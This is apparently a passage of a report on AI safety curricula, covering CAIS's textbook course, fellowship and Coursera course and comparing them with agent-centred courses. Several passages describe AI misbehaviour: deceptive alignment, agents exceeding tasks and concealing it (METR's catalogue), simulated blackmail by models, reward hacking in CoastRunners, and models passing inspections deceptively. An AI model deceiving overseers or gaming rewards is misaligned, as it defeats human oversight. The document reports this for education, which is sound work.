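They distinguish four ways for the fields to deal with their disagreements: confrontation, disengagement, working side by side on separate agendas, and "critical bridging", in which people state their differences openly and look for problems to solve together. The textbook is closest to working side by side. It gives fairness its own section and leaves many present harms to other authors. A lecturer who wanted more bridging could ask students to analyse COMPAS with the risk equation, STAMP and the three definitions of fairness.

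## The online course based on the textbook, 2024 to early 2026

The Center for AI Safety launched the textbook together with an online course for people who wanted to study it in a group. The course was free and required no technical background. It took about five hours a week, so participants could fit it around a job or a degree. They would spend nine weeks reading, watching lecture videos and meeting online in small groups, each with a facilitator, and then four weeks on a project of their own, such as a short piece of research.

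In 2025, the Center for AI Safety advertised the course as 12 weeks long instead of 13. Participants still spent the last four weeks on projects, according to *Featured Projects*, which left eight weeks for discussions. The textbook has eight chapters, so a group could cover one a week. Reading the whole book in those eight weeks would have meant reading about 60 pages a week.

CAIS scheduled four cohorts:

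| Cohort | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | July to October 2024 | 13 weeks, as announced |
| Spring 2025 | 19 February to 9 May 2025 | 12 weeks |
| Summer 2025 | 23 June to 14 September 2025 | 12 weeks |
| Winter 2025–26 | 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026 | 13 weeks, perhaps with a holiday break |

The first cohort had 240 participants, more than twice as many as the two 2023 cohorts of the technical course combined. In June 2025, Connor Smith gave a total of more than 500 students, which leaves more than 260 for the spring cohort unless he was also counting people about to start in the summer. No similar figure is available for the last two cohorts.

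CAIS does not seem to have run another cohort since February 2026. In late November, Hendrycks's course website directed visitors to a shorter, updated version on Coursera and gave no dates for new discussion groups. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) announced the Coursera version in October, in issue #83 of CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter*. No other course appears in the newsletter's headlines from June to November 2026.

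### Who CAIS looked for and who came

At first CAIS advertised the course to students and professionals in general, especially those wondering how to contribute to AI safety through research or another career. For spring 2025 it promised participants from a mix of disciplines and countries. It said the course would help people address problems such as terrorists and other non-state groups misusing AI, and international competition eroding safety standards. Both problems could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted.

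CAIS also recruited political scientists directly. In May, Edson (2025), who worked for CAIS, advertised the summer cohort on the European Political Science Association's mailing list in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*. Edson argued that economic and military uses of AI could upset the balance of power between countries and threaten peace, that people who study politics and international relations could help shape international norms, and that the course would help them apply their skills to AI safety. In October Edson sent the list almost the same message about the winter cohort. Subscribers had 13 days to apply for the summer cohort and seven for the winter one, about as little notice as CAIS had given for the technical course in autumn 2022.

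Much less is known about who answered these appeals. Woodside published the summer scholars' countries, years of study and previous experience, but there seems to be no such breakdown for the textbook course. The best available evidence is a list of eight projects that CAIS picked from the spring and summer 2025 cohorts. Judging by their titles, four are about testing AI systems or protecting them from attack, three are about policy and one is about philosophy.

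The two projects CAIS chose as the summer's best were both technical, although Edson had advertised that cohort to political scientists. Marshall Jiang studied how adversarial attacks affect Gauss-Newton, a method for fitting models to data. Sachit Malik worked on detecting attacks that hijack a group of cooperating AI agents. The course evidently attracted some people who could have taken the technical course, but the best projects are a poor guide to the average participant.

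### Three projects from spring 2025

Devina Jain's course project, *From Scores to Trust* (2025), proposed a rubric for rating AI benchmarks on ten criteria, each worth up to three points. As an engineer at Cruise, a self-driving car company, Jain had designed a checklist for deciding whether simulated driving predicted safety on real roads. Jain adapted the idea to language models and credited the rubric partly to the course's group discussions.

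Jain applied seven of the criteria to MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that Hendrycks created. GPT-4.1 answered 300 randomly chosen questions, then answered them again after Jain reworded them, added small errors or shuffled the wrong answers. Its score fell by no more than two percentage points. But about 80% of the questions were too easy to distinguish strong models, a serious weakness in a test meant to rank them.

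Jain also found that the confidence interval around the score was 7.5 percentage points wide, so a rise from 87% to 90% could be chance. That is true of a 300-question sample. It does not settle the question that opens the post, which is whether Claude 3's lead over GPT-4, of roughly 90% to 86%, was real progress or noise. Jain's sample was about 2% of MMLU. The whole test is therefore about 50 times as large, and because the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, it would be only about one point wide:

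7.5 ÷ √50 ≈ 1.1

A four-point lead on the whole test would be hard to attribute to chance in which questions were included. Another of Jain's checks relied on three runs of the same small model classifying questions the same way. Copies of one model can easily make the same mistake, and Jain sensibly suggested having people check a sample.

Nate Sharpe's project, a policy essay titled *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, received an honourable mention. It argues that people should not build AGI until they are far more confident that it is safe. The essay uses the textbook's four sources of catastrophe and describes much the same trap as the textbook's race game.

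Sharpe's main evidence that restraint is possible comes from history. Governments banned biological weapons and kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, and biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s while they worked out safety rules. Sharpe concedes that these cases were easier. Inspectors can detect a nuclear test more easily than a forbidden training run, and nobody stood to make much money from testing bombs in the atmosphere.

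In the essay, Sharpe says a pause is not yet feasible or quite warranted, and prefers that governments agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger one. Meanwhile, companies could build systems that are intelligent, general or autonomous, or perhaps any two of these, but not all three. This is more practical than a demand to stop everything, but it doesn't solve the race problem. Sharpe concedes that how to keep enough countries and companies from defecting is "left as an exercise for the reader".

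Sharpe posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 May 2025, the day after the cohort was due to end. While making final revisions, Sharpe had found several older forum posts that made many of the same points. A newcomer with four weeks for a project can easily repeat existing work, and a facilitator who knows the literature could point this work out early.

Alexander Golubski's project, one of the spring's three best, was closer to what CAIS was asking of political scientists. Golubski examined whether China might centralise its computing power by 2030. The answer matters for the textbook's proposals on controlling AI chips, because inspectors could count chips more easily in a few large data centres than in many small ones.

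Jain and Sharpe had both finished the course and done well in it. Another participant thanked CAIS in a comment on its 2024 review, saying the course had "helped me grow my understanding of the field". People who dropped out or found the course a waste of time had less reason to write about it.

### How many people finished?

No completion figure is readily available for any of the four cohorts. CAIS's 2024 review gives the number of participants but not how many finished. CAIS's *Field Building Projects* links to impact reports for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025, when three of the cohorts began.

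The best comparison is a course run at almost the same time by BlueDot Impact, which took over AGI Safety Fundamentals from EA Cambridge. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project. BlueDot judged 56% of those projects to be high quality, so 28% of all participants submitted a high-quality project.

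At the same rates, about 160 of CAIS's first 240 participants would have attended an eighth session and 120 would have submitted a project. But only 36% of participants had submitted projects in BlueDot's March 2024 course, and 17% in the one that began in February 2023. At 17%, CAIS would have received about 40 projects.

Jones thought the improvement between March and June might have come from changes to the project phase. BlueDot kept people in the same groups, gave them templates for proposals and write-ups, had them set goals at each meeting, and showed them good examples from earlier courses. Whether CAIS offered similar help could matter as much as how motivated its participants were.

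The two courses also differed in ways that could have raised or lowered the numbers. BlueDot taught technical alignment research, and several participants found its week on interpreting the inner workings of neural networks very difficult. CAIS's course was meant to be easier to follow, which might have kept more people in it but might also have attracted more people with only a casual interest. The requirements for CAIS's completion certificate may not have matched either of BlueDot's measures. At least one person, Chris Leong, has facilitated for both organisations, according to the ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*.

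About 60% of CAIS's ML Safety Scholars graduated, but they were studying nearly full time for a stipend, so that figure is not a much better guide to how many people complete the online course.

Dropouts also affect the people who stay. As attendance fell, BlueDot had to break up some groups that had become too small and ask their members to join strangers or change their meeting times, which frustrated participants and facilitators. CAIS's course also depended on small groups, so a low completion rate would probably have made the course worse for the people who finished.

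BlueDot's experience also suggests limits on what the projects could achieve. Its participants had about 20 hours for a project, the same as CAIS's four weeks at five hours each, and some thought this too little for anything substantial. Some also got little useful feedback from their groups, because the others were working on different subjects and lacked the relevant expertise. That could be a bigger problem in CAIS's course, which deliberately mixes engineers, philosophers and political scientists, though the mix should help when they discuss the textbook.

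### Groningen changes courses

CAIS's material also reached people who never joined one of its cohorts. BlueDot suggested a CAIS video as optional viewing in its session on robustness, and participants who had found the main introductory video too basic tended to appreciate it. A group in Groningen, in the Netherlands, planned to replace its whole curriculum with CAIS's material.

The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG), which is independent of the city's university, announced in its *Courses* that it would switch to the CAIS course for the 2024–25 academic year. Over two years, it had taught AI Safety Fundamentals, a version of the Cambridge course, to more than 40 students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates.

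AISIG wanted a broader scope, and wrote that the new course went beyond problems of control and misalignment to include malicious use, accidents during AI development, and enfeeblement, in which people depend so heavily on AI that they can no longer manage without it. Students who had taken the old course were welcome to take the new one.

AISIG planned two groups because most of its students had either a technical or a legal background. Both groups would study the technology and its governance. The technical group would have extra sessions on topics such as adversarial attacks, complex systems and the inner workings of neural networks. The governance group would spend more time on real cases that raise legal and social problems. Students could choose either group, regardless of their background.

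Before switching to the CAIS material, AISIG had already offered separate technical and governance courses in Groningen, each taking about four hours a week for eight weeks. The CAIS material added a shared account of the dangers for both groups, including dangers that do not involve an AI system escaping control.

The new version also required more time, with two to four hours of reading and two hours of discussion each week. AISIG kept the meetings in person and, like CAIS, ended the course with a project. AISIG explained in its announcement why it preferred the CAIS course, but the announcement came before teaching began, so it cannot show whether students learned more from the new course than from the old one.

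## The 2026 fellowship for social scientists and lawyers, and the Coursera course

In March 2026, a month after the last scheduled cohort of the textbook course ended, CAIS was taking applications for the AI and Society Fellowship, a summer of paid research at its San Francisco offices. The fellowship was meant to give a few scholars time, money and colleagues. In October, CAIS announced a short Coursera course that anyone can take alone, which gives each student much less than the fellowship but can take far more people.

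### Wealth, accountability and competition between states

CAIS planned the fellowship for 1 June to 21 August 2026. It was for people in economics, law, international relations and related fields such as political philosophy and security studies. CAIS named three broad subjects: how power and wealth are distributed, how the public can oversee AI developers and hold them accountable, and how states compete over technology. Fellows chose their own projects.

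The textbook had raised all three subjects without settling them. An economist could study what would happen to wages if machines replaced workers in most kinds of jobs, and who would own the machines. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' published plans named nobody with the authority to scale back a deployment, and a lawyer could ask whether the law should require companies to name someone. A scholar of international relations could study how two rival countries might each check that the other was not secretly training a forbidden system. CAIS wanted forecasts as well as proposals, such as institutions and policies that could help societies cope.

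CAIS had turned to philosophers in 2022 because it thought the field's concepts were unclear. It turned to social scientists and lawyers because they understand incentives, markets, legal systems and international politics, and it expected them to provide some of the most important insights about who benefits from AI and who bears the risk. This fits Hendrycks's view that a failure to cooperate is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. If two companies both know that rushing is dangerous and rush anyway, a well-designed fine might stop them when a better definition of alignment will not.

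Including these disciplines is easier to justify than including philosophers, because economists and lawyers already have evidence about how fines, liability rules and treaties work. But their knowledge comes mostly from other industries, and CAIS did not require earlier research on AI. A lawyer who did not know what a company can detect inside its own models might propose an unenforceable rule. CAIS partly addressed this by preferring applicants who had already thought about how AI affects their discipline and by offering them help from its own researchers.

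The guest speakers announced by April came mostly from the fellows' own fields. Three of the eight were law professors, two were economists and two worked on politics or international affairs. The eighth was a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. Four of the thirteen guest speakers for the 2023 philosophy fellows were AI researchers, so the 2026 fellows probably depended more on CAIS staff for technical knowledge.

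CAIS had its own views on some of these subjects. It lists *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. CAIS staff released another paper, *AI Deterrence by Betrayal*, four days before the fellowship was due to start. Fellows working on competition between states would have had well-informed people to argue with, but might also have felt some pressure to agree with their hosts. Two of the 2023 philosophers later questioned how the whole field is defined, which suggests that such pressure was not overwhelming in 2023.

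### Less than half the time

The stipend was $25,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026). The table compares the advertised terms with those of the philosophy fellowship.

| | Philosophy fellowship, 2023 | AI and Society Fellowship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned dates | 9 January to 4 August | 1 June to 21 August |
| Length | 30 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Grant or stipend | $60,000 | $25,000 |
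| Housing money | $20,000 | None by default |
| Total per week | About $2,670 | About $2,080 |
| Other costs covered | Travel, student fees, lunch and dinner | Travel to and from San Francisco, lunch and dinner |
| Who could apply | Doctoral students in philosophy; anyone with a doctorate | Professors; people with a PhD or JD (the standard US law degree) or studying for one; researchers with equivalent experience |
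| Main result expected | A published analysis of an unclear concept | Initial results that could become an article, blog post or lecture series |

Excluding housing money, weekly pay rose only slightly, from $2,000 in 2023 to about $2,080 in 2026, but the 2026 fellows had to pay San Francisco rent out of their stipends. CAIS described the two fellowships as similar in size. If it took twelve fellows again, their stipends would have totaled $300,000, compared with $960,000 for twelve full packages in 2023.

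The shorter programme was also easier for academics to attend. It fell within the summer break at most American universities, so many professors could go without giving up teaching. CAIS arranged for an outside organisation to sponsor visas for eligible foreign scholars.

Applicants may have had little time to prepare. A media-law website at the University of North Carolina published the advertisement on 22 March, two days before applications closed, although CAIS may have advertised elsewhere earlier. Applicants needed a CV, a writing sample, a short research proposal and a statement of their goals. CAIS interviewed selected applicants remotely and promised decisions by mid-April, about six weeks before the start of the fellowship.

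### Results within three to six months

CAIS particularly wanted projects that could produce something within three to six months, even if the work continued afterwards. Fellows were to finish the summer with a substantial interim result and present it at a workshop for the other fellows and invited academics. CAIS would also accept a lecture series or a course for others in the fellow's discipline, provided it was rigorous and useful.

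CAIS wanted papers out quickly because, in its view, research on AI's effects on society is at an early stage, so work published soon can have an unusually large influence on later research. Its cost-effectiveness modellers had made a similar argument in 2023, when they valued research done a year later at 20% less. If the same rate applied to publication, bringing a paper out a year early would be worthwhile only if rushing reduced its value by less than a fifth, and a rushed paper that got the effect of a liability rule backwards would lose much more than that.

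Academic publishing can easily take a year, though, as it did for D'Alessandro, and much of that time adds little to the research. Sharing a draft early lets other people use it and find its mistakes. The final workshop could have done the same, since the invited academics had less reason than CAIS to judge the results favorably.

The philosophers' schedule shows how tight twelve weeks would be. By the end of their twelfth week, on 31 March 2023, Thornley had released a draft on coherence. D'Alessandro's draft on deontology followed in May, and the Center for AI Safety dates Gallow's draft on power-seeking to 14 June and Barrington's on absolute constraints to 19 July. The joint article by Harding and three colleagues came out on 30 June. Even the short pieces for a wider public did not appear until July, when Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini published a blog post on AI wellbeing on the 4th and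 Sharadin wrote in a Hong Kong newspaper on the 6th.

Most of these came between the fourth and sixth months, so CAIS's hope of results within six months was realistic. But the 2023 fellows were still together in San Francisco when they finished them, whereas the 2026 fellows would have been back at their universities for the autumn term, with classes to teach and no CAIS researchers nearby.

### Who took part

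CAIS does not seem to have published a list of the fellows. One of them was Christian Turner, an associate professor at the University of Georgia School of Law. The school announced that Turner would research AI governance and work with academics from the other disciplines.

Turner was already working on AI policy. Earlier in 2026, Turner had spent a week at the Georgian Institute of Public Affairs in Tbilisi, Georgia, training staff to use AI and helping the institute develop rules for it. The US embassy there funded the trip. A fellowship that lets someone like Turner spend a summer on research could still be valuable, but it would not draw a newcomer to AI.

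The fellowship was due to begin on 1 June 2026, and the six months after that date ended on 1 December. No paper, post or lecture series that a fellow produced there is easy to find. The headlines of the AI Safety Newsletter, which CAIS publishes about every two weeks, do not mention the fellowship between June and late November. In November, the newest item under conceptual research on CAIS's home page was dated 1 June. The page still gave the March application deadline, and CAIS still listed the fellowship among its active projects.

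This is weak evidence that the fellows produced little. CAIS's home page lists only one of the many papers published by the philosophy fellows, the survey of AI deception that CAIS staff helped to write. The 2026 fellows may also have shared drafts privately or sent them to journals that have not yet decided. But CAIS had asked for usable results on a short timeline, so it is reasonable to expect some to be public by now. By July 2023, six months into the philosophy fellowship, several of its papers were public.

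CAIS can evaluate the programme well because every applicant submitted a research proposal, so it knows what both the fellows and the rejected applicants intended to study. In a year or two, it could check which group was more likely to have carried out its projects, and whether the fellows' work had changed direction during the summer.

### An abridged textbook on Coursera

The Coursera course is called Introduction to AI Safety. Hiscott and Hendrycks announced it as new on 13 October 2026, though they may have opened it some days earlier. It is free, and Hendrycks describes it as an abridged and updated version of the textbook. The first module explains what AI can do today and what drives its progress. The second covers the major risks, and the third ways to govern AI.

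CAIS has not listed what it cut, but comparing the three modules with the book's eight chapters gives some idea. The first module corresponds roughly to the chapter on AI fundamentals, the second to the overview of catastrophic risks, perhaps with parts of the chapter on single-agent safety, and the third to the chapter on governance. The chapters on safety engineering, complex systems, ethics and collective action, which fill about 270 of the book's roughly 490 pages, have no module of their own.

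Some of that material is probably still in the three modules. CAIS gives malicious use, competitive pressures and loss of control as examples of the risks in the course, and it would be hard to explain competitive pressures without something like the race game. Those examples match three of the textbook's four sources of catastrophe. They leave out organisational risks, which the safety engineering chapter does most to explain. CAIS may have omitted these only to keep the description short. If the course omits them too, students will miss the idea that a disaster can happen when every part works as designed and nobody means any harm.

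The Coursera course's title is also shorter, without the book's "Ethics, and Society". A third of the modules are about governance, so the course still covers society, but it seems to have cut more of the ethics. The textbook spends 79 pages on what a safe AI system should aim for, and none of the course descriptions mentions that question.

By 2026, the textbook clearly needed updating. AI agents were doing long software projects, and a student who judged the danger by the textbook's example of ChaosGPT would badly underestimate it. New laws in Europe and California had also made the governance chapter out of date.

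The new version will soon need further updates. The newsletter issue that announced it led with an accord on voluntary safety practices, which President Trump had published only two weeks earlier. Six American companies had signed the accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A facilitator can bring such news to the next meeting, but someone has to revise a recorded course to include it.

### Learning without a group

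Anyone can start the Coursera course without applying or waiting for a cohort. CAIS also does not need to find a facilitator for every group, so the course could reach many more people for the same money.

It is unclear how many people the Coursera course has reached. CAIS says on its home page that the older textbook course has trained more than 1,000 people, about twice the total Smith gave in June 2025, but it gives no figure for the new one. An enrolment figure would need careful interpretation anyway, because starting a free online course takes almost no commitment. If 60% of a 240-person cohort finished the facilitated course and only 5% of Coursera students finished theirs, Coursera would need 2,880 students to match the cohort's 144 finishers, and its finishers would have completed a shorter course.

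CAIS recommended the facilitated version of its technical course to people who wanted "additional support, community, and accountability" while they worked through the lectures. Accountability probably matters most for finishing a course, because people who have to discuss a chapter with a group have a reason to read it before they meet.

A group also helps people who have misunderstood something. A quiz can show that an answer is wrong, but it usually doesn't reveal why a particular student believed it. After watching the 2022 lectures alone, zeshen got answers from Woodside by publishing a long review, but few students will do that.

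The loss is probably greatest where informed people disagree. A student working alone can check that both developers in the race game will rush, but will find it harder to judge whether real companies resemble those developers, or whether an AI system would acquire a goal of self-preservation that further training could not remove. An economist, an engineer and a lawyer would probably doubt different steps of the argument, and the textbook course deliberately put such people in the same discussions.

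Participants in the older course also did their own projects. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) selected work on subjects including how company insiders could help keep AI safe, whether AI systems reason, and how models make ethical decisions over long simulated scenarios. CAIS does not mention a project in its descriptions of the Coursera course, so students who want to try research will probably have to find their own subject and someone to criticise their work.

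Local groups such as AISIG in Groningen could make up for much of this by holding weekly meetings on the Coursera modules. Members would watch the lectures at home, and the group would need only a room and someone who knew the subject well enough to lead the discussion.

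## How CAIS's curricula differ from agent-centred courses

Before AISIG switched to CAIS's material, it taught a version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the Cambridge course. Other organisations still teach courses derived from it. These courses are agent-centred, meaning their syllabuses are built around how a capable AI agent could acquire and pursue goals its makers did not intend. CAIS's curricula cover this as one of several dangers.

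### AGI Safety Fundamentals and its successors

For the round of AGI Safety Fundamentals that began in January 2022, Richard Ngo arranged the readings into seven weeks. Participants began with what AGI is and when it might arrive, then studied how an AGI could end up with goals that conflict with people's, and how it might deceive its overseers or cause a catastrophe. The next two weeks covered ways to train AI on human behaviour and feedback, and ways to supervise work that is too hard for a person to judge directly, such as splitting it into smaller tasks. Participants then spent a week on other research approaches and finished with governance.

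The syllabus relied on a distinction between outer and inner alignment. Developers train a system with a reward, a number that stands in for what they want. **Outer alignment** means that the reward matches what the developers want. The Lego-stacking agent failed in this way because its developers rewarded the wrong thing. **Inner alignment** means that the goal the system learns matches the reward. The simulated mouse was an inner failure, since it learned the wrong goal from the right reward.

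The two failures have different remedies. A better reward might have fixed the Lego agent. It would not have fixed the mouse, but putting the cheese in different places during training might have.

Deceptive alignment, in which a system with the wrong goal pretends to have the right one during training, is an especially difficult kind of inner alignment failure. Such a system can earn as much reward as a well-aligned one, so developers can't use reward to tell the two apart.

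Later courses developed the same ideas. Ngo's *Alignment 201 curriculum* is a follow-up course with a week on preventing systems from learning the wrong goals and an optional track on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* takes 75 minutes and includes arguments that an AI system might deliberately plan towards a misaligned goal.

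MIT AI Alignment, a student group at MIT, runs an eight-week reading group, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), that is still close to Ngo's design. Four of its eight main units are about the model itself, with one each on outer alignment, inner alignment, controlling and overseeing models, and testing them and examining their internals. Between spring and summer 2026, MIT AI Alignment revised the testing unit to include the detection of deceptive AI and models' awareness of being evaluated.

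BlueDot Impact, which took over the Cambridge course, has moved further from it and in 2026 teaches several separate courses. *AGI Strategy* is a 25-hour introduction for people from any background. *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours and covers training methods, evaluations, the inner workings of models and ways to control them. One participant's notes, also titled *Technical AI Safety* (2025), list deception and scheming among the course's main subjects. *Frontier AI Governance* takes about 40 hours.

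### The curricula side by side

The table compares three agent-centred courses or their successors with CAIS's two main curricula.

| | AGI Safety Fundamentals, early 2022 | MIT reading group, 2026 | BlueDot's technical course, 2026 | CAIS technical course | CAIS textbook course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A future AGI and its goals | An advanced AI model | A model and the defences around it | A machine-learning system and its hazards | AI systems, their developers, and governments |
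| Main threat | Misaligned AGI | Misaligned AI, then misuse and gradual loss of human influence | Misaligned or misused models | Attacks, accidents and wrong goals | Malicious use, races, organisational accidents, rogue AIs |
| Deceptive alignment | Central to the early weeks | Part of the inner alignment unit | One main subject among several | A reason to study trojans | Part of one chapter |
| Organisations and states | One week, or a separate governance track | One unit | Companies' safety tests; a separate governance course | Safety engineering and systemic safety, but no governance lecture | Several chapters |
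| Prerequisites | None, though a technical background helped | None listed; includes a self-paced introduction to machine learning | A basic idea of how language models learn | Deep learning and university mathematics | None |
| Assignments | A short exercise each week, then a project | None outside meetings | Reading, writing and a one-page plan | Written work and programming | A four-week project |
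| Intended learner | Mainly people with a technical background | Newcomers | Researchers, engineers and people early in their careers | Machine-learning students and researchers | Students and professionals in any field |

Agent-centred courses aren't necessarily more technical. CAIS's technical course had the hardest prerequisites and the most programming, but it included less material on deceptive alignment than Ngo's syllabus did. Ngo's participants could discuss how an AGI might deceive its developers without ever having trained a model.

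BlueDot later added more practical work to its alignment course. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) describes sessions in which participants tried to break real AI models and explored the concepts a model represents internally. In the feedback survey, 6% of responses asked for more technical content, and BlueDot added optional exercises.

### A textbook that does both

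The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which is separate from CAIS, publishes a free textbook, *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), that combines the two approaches. It begins with AI's growing capabilities, then divides the risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks (problems that arise when AI interacts with other complex systems). It also covers strategies for all three and devotes a chapter to company, national and international governance.

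The remaining five chapters are technical. One is about specifying what developers want, roughly the problem of outer alignment. Another explains how a system can learn an unintended goal and how it might come to deceive people. The other three cover evaluations, supervising systems that surpass human abilities, and interpretability. Readers therefore get a broad view of the dangers before a detailed account of misaligned agents.

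CAIS's textbook has no chapter on specification or learned goals, and the Atlas has none on ethics or collective action. But the Atlas's alignment material does raise the ethical question of what an assistant should do when told to fetch coffee. It could follow the literal words, make the coffee the way its owner likes it, suggest tea for health reasons, or act in the owner's interests whatever the instruction. CeSIA treats choosing among these as part of aligning even one system with one person. Hendrycks covers similar choices in his ethics chapter, where readers also have to weigh many people's interests against one another.

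According to CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, two French universities built a master's-level course from the Atlas, with seven two-hour sessions and a project. AI Safety Collab, an international programme, also used it for a cohort of 236 people, nearly as many as CAIS's first textbook cohort.

### The boat race, examined both ways

OpenAI researchers trained the boat-racing agent mentioned in the 2021 paper, using the score in the game CoastRunners as its reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

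In an agent-centred course, students would ask which objective the researchers specified and which one the agent learned. The researchers specified the score, and the agent learned to get a high score. Inner alignment therefore seems to have held, and outer alignment failed.

Ngo assigned an article in which Google DeepMind (2020) explained the case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a larger goal. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, which ignores any discount on later rewards, the reward for each move is

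F = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

Φ is a measure of progress, such as the percentage of the course completed. A boat that moves from 40% to 43% earns 3 points and loses them when it circles back, so a full circle earns nothing. In CoastRunners, the boat earned points for hitting three more targets on every circle.

A bonus for finishing would be a weaker remedy. If a normal race earns 1,000 points and circling earns 1,200, a 300-point bonus makes racing the better choice, but only until a more capable agent finds a loop worth 1,400. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, who would nearly all try to finish, or having people rate its behaviour. It thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.

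CAIS's technical course did not make this analysis as easy. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, zeshen grouped the boat and the mouse together as systems whose goals failed to carry over to new conditions. This hides the difference between giving a system the wrong reward and a system learning the wrong lesson from the right reward, which need different remedies.

A student of the CAIS textbook could also ask who chose the score. The game's makers designed the score for human players, who already knew they were supposed to race. OpenAI reused it in an internal benchmark for comparing learning algorithms on racing games, and assumed that a high score would mean good racing.

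The student could then ask what checks existed. Anyone who watched the boat could see the problem, but someone who saw only the benchmark results would have concluded that the agent raced better than people. A second measure, such as whether the boat finished the race, would have revealed the mistake. Safety engineers would look for a check like this even if they did not know how the agent learned.

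Finally, the student would ask what pressure there was to ship. OpenAI describes an internal experiment in a video game, with no product to release and nobody at risk, so there is little to analyse here. The question would matter more if a company were selling an autopilot for real boats. Engineers might discover the circling a week before a rival's launch, and managers might tell them to block off that one lagoon and release the product anyway. Outer alignment would explain why the autopilot circled, and the race game would help explain why it reached customers.

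### The case for each approach

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) provides the main argument for putting the agent at the centre. It argues that AGI trained like today's most capable models could act deceptively to earn more reward, learn goals that carry over to situations outside its training, and seek power to achieve them. If one such system could permanently take control from people, its goals would matter more than almost anything else about the world.

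Good institutions alone would not remove this danger. A government can require companies to release only safe models, but the rule is useful only if inspectors can tell a safe model from one that merely behaves well during inspections. Someone has to learn how to do that, and chapters on ethics, collective action and governance won't teach it.

There is also much more evidence about misbehaving agents than there was in 2021. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something or avoid detection. The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is, because it doesn't count the tasks that went well.

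Fixing known failures has not been enough either. Anthropic found that leading models would resort to blackmail in some simulated situations, and later reported substantial progress in reducing this. When its researchers explored a wider range of simulated workplaces in 2026, they found other worrying behaviour.

Single incidents are still far from evidence of a system that could take over. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that studies have not shown a lasting goal hostile to human control in any deployed frontier model. The evidence therefore supports teaching about misaligned agents but does not establish that one system would be decisive.

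The argument for a broad curriculum is that many disasters do not require a misaligned agent. In the textbook's story about an engineered virus, the model does exactly what its users ask. *The Multi-Agent Minefield* points out that arms races and runaway competition arise from interactions between several systems, so testing one model by itself could miss them. The definition of outer alignment has a related weakness, because it compares a reward with what the developers want, and developers can want something that harms everyone else.

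One argument for a broad curriculum is that even if researchers solved both outer and inner alignment, misuse and war would remain, and companies might still skip the new methods if they were expensive. If every company and government acted responsibly but alignment remained unsolved, they could at least agree to wait. However, waiting works only if everyone does it, and the textbook's race game shows how hard that is.

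How quickly people could lose control of AI probably matters most in choosing between the approaches. If an AI system could gain decisive power within days, institutions would have little time to respond, and students would do best to learn how to prevent such a system from having bad goals. If people lost control over years, through many systems and decisions, those who understood companies and governments would have repeated chances to intervene. Nobody knows which is more likely, so a broad introduction seems sensible for most newcomers. After that, people who will train or test models need to learn much more about misaligned agents than the textbook's single-agent chapter covers.

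### How far the courses had converged by 2026

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety told applicants that its technical course "does not overlap much" with AGI Safety Fundamentals. The center's textbook course and what BlueDot teaches now appear to overlap more.

BlueDot Impact decided in 2025 that its courses were not comprehensive enough. Its staff had been surprised by the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model and interviewed more than 50 experts. BlueDot then planned its new courses around defence in depth, one of the textbook's eight principles of safe design, and illustrated it with the Swiss cheese model. The plan's five layers were preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what models do, helping society withstand attacks, and adapting to advanced AI. BlueDot wanted to train treaty negotiators, economists and biosecurity experts as well as alignment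 researchers.

BlueDot Impact has carried out much of this plan. Participants in its AGI Strategy course choose one of four threats listed in BlueDot's *Racing to a Better Future* to study: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. A misaligned agent could contribute to any of these, but none of their titles mentions one. By this measure, BlueDot's introductory course is less agent-centred than CAIS's textbook, which lists rogue AIs as one of four sources of catastrophe. One participant, who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, wrote in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course* that the course treats AGI as a strategic issue as well as a technical one, with incentives and institutions as "the real drivers".

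CAIS made a smaller shift in the other direction. Its textbook covers power-seeking more fully than the 2022 lectures did, but still discusses misaligned agents mainly in one of its eight chapters.

The MIT group has broadened the range of threats it teaches, but it still gives governance one unit in eight, about the same share as the one week in seven that Ngo gave it in early 2022. Its unit on threat models includes bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and gradual disempowerment, and its governance unit covers tort law and export controls. The courses now cover largely the same risks, but their teachers still disagree about how to divide students' time among topics.

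### What learners know afterwards

No published study appears to compare students of agent-centred courses with students of CAIS's courses. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) compares the syllabuses of AI courses but not what their students learned. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, 2026) evaluates a seven-week university course in Japan by surveying its students, who felt they had learned a lot.

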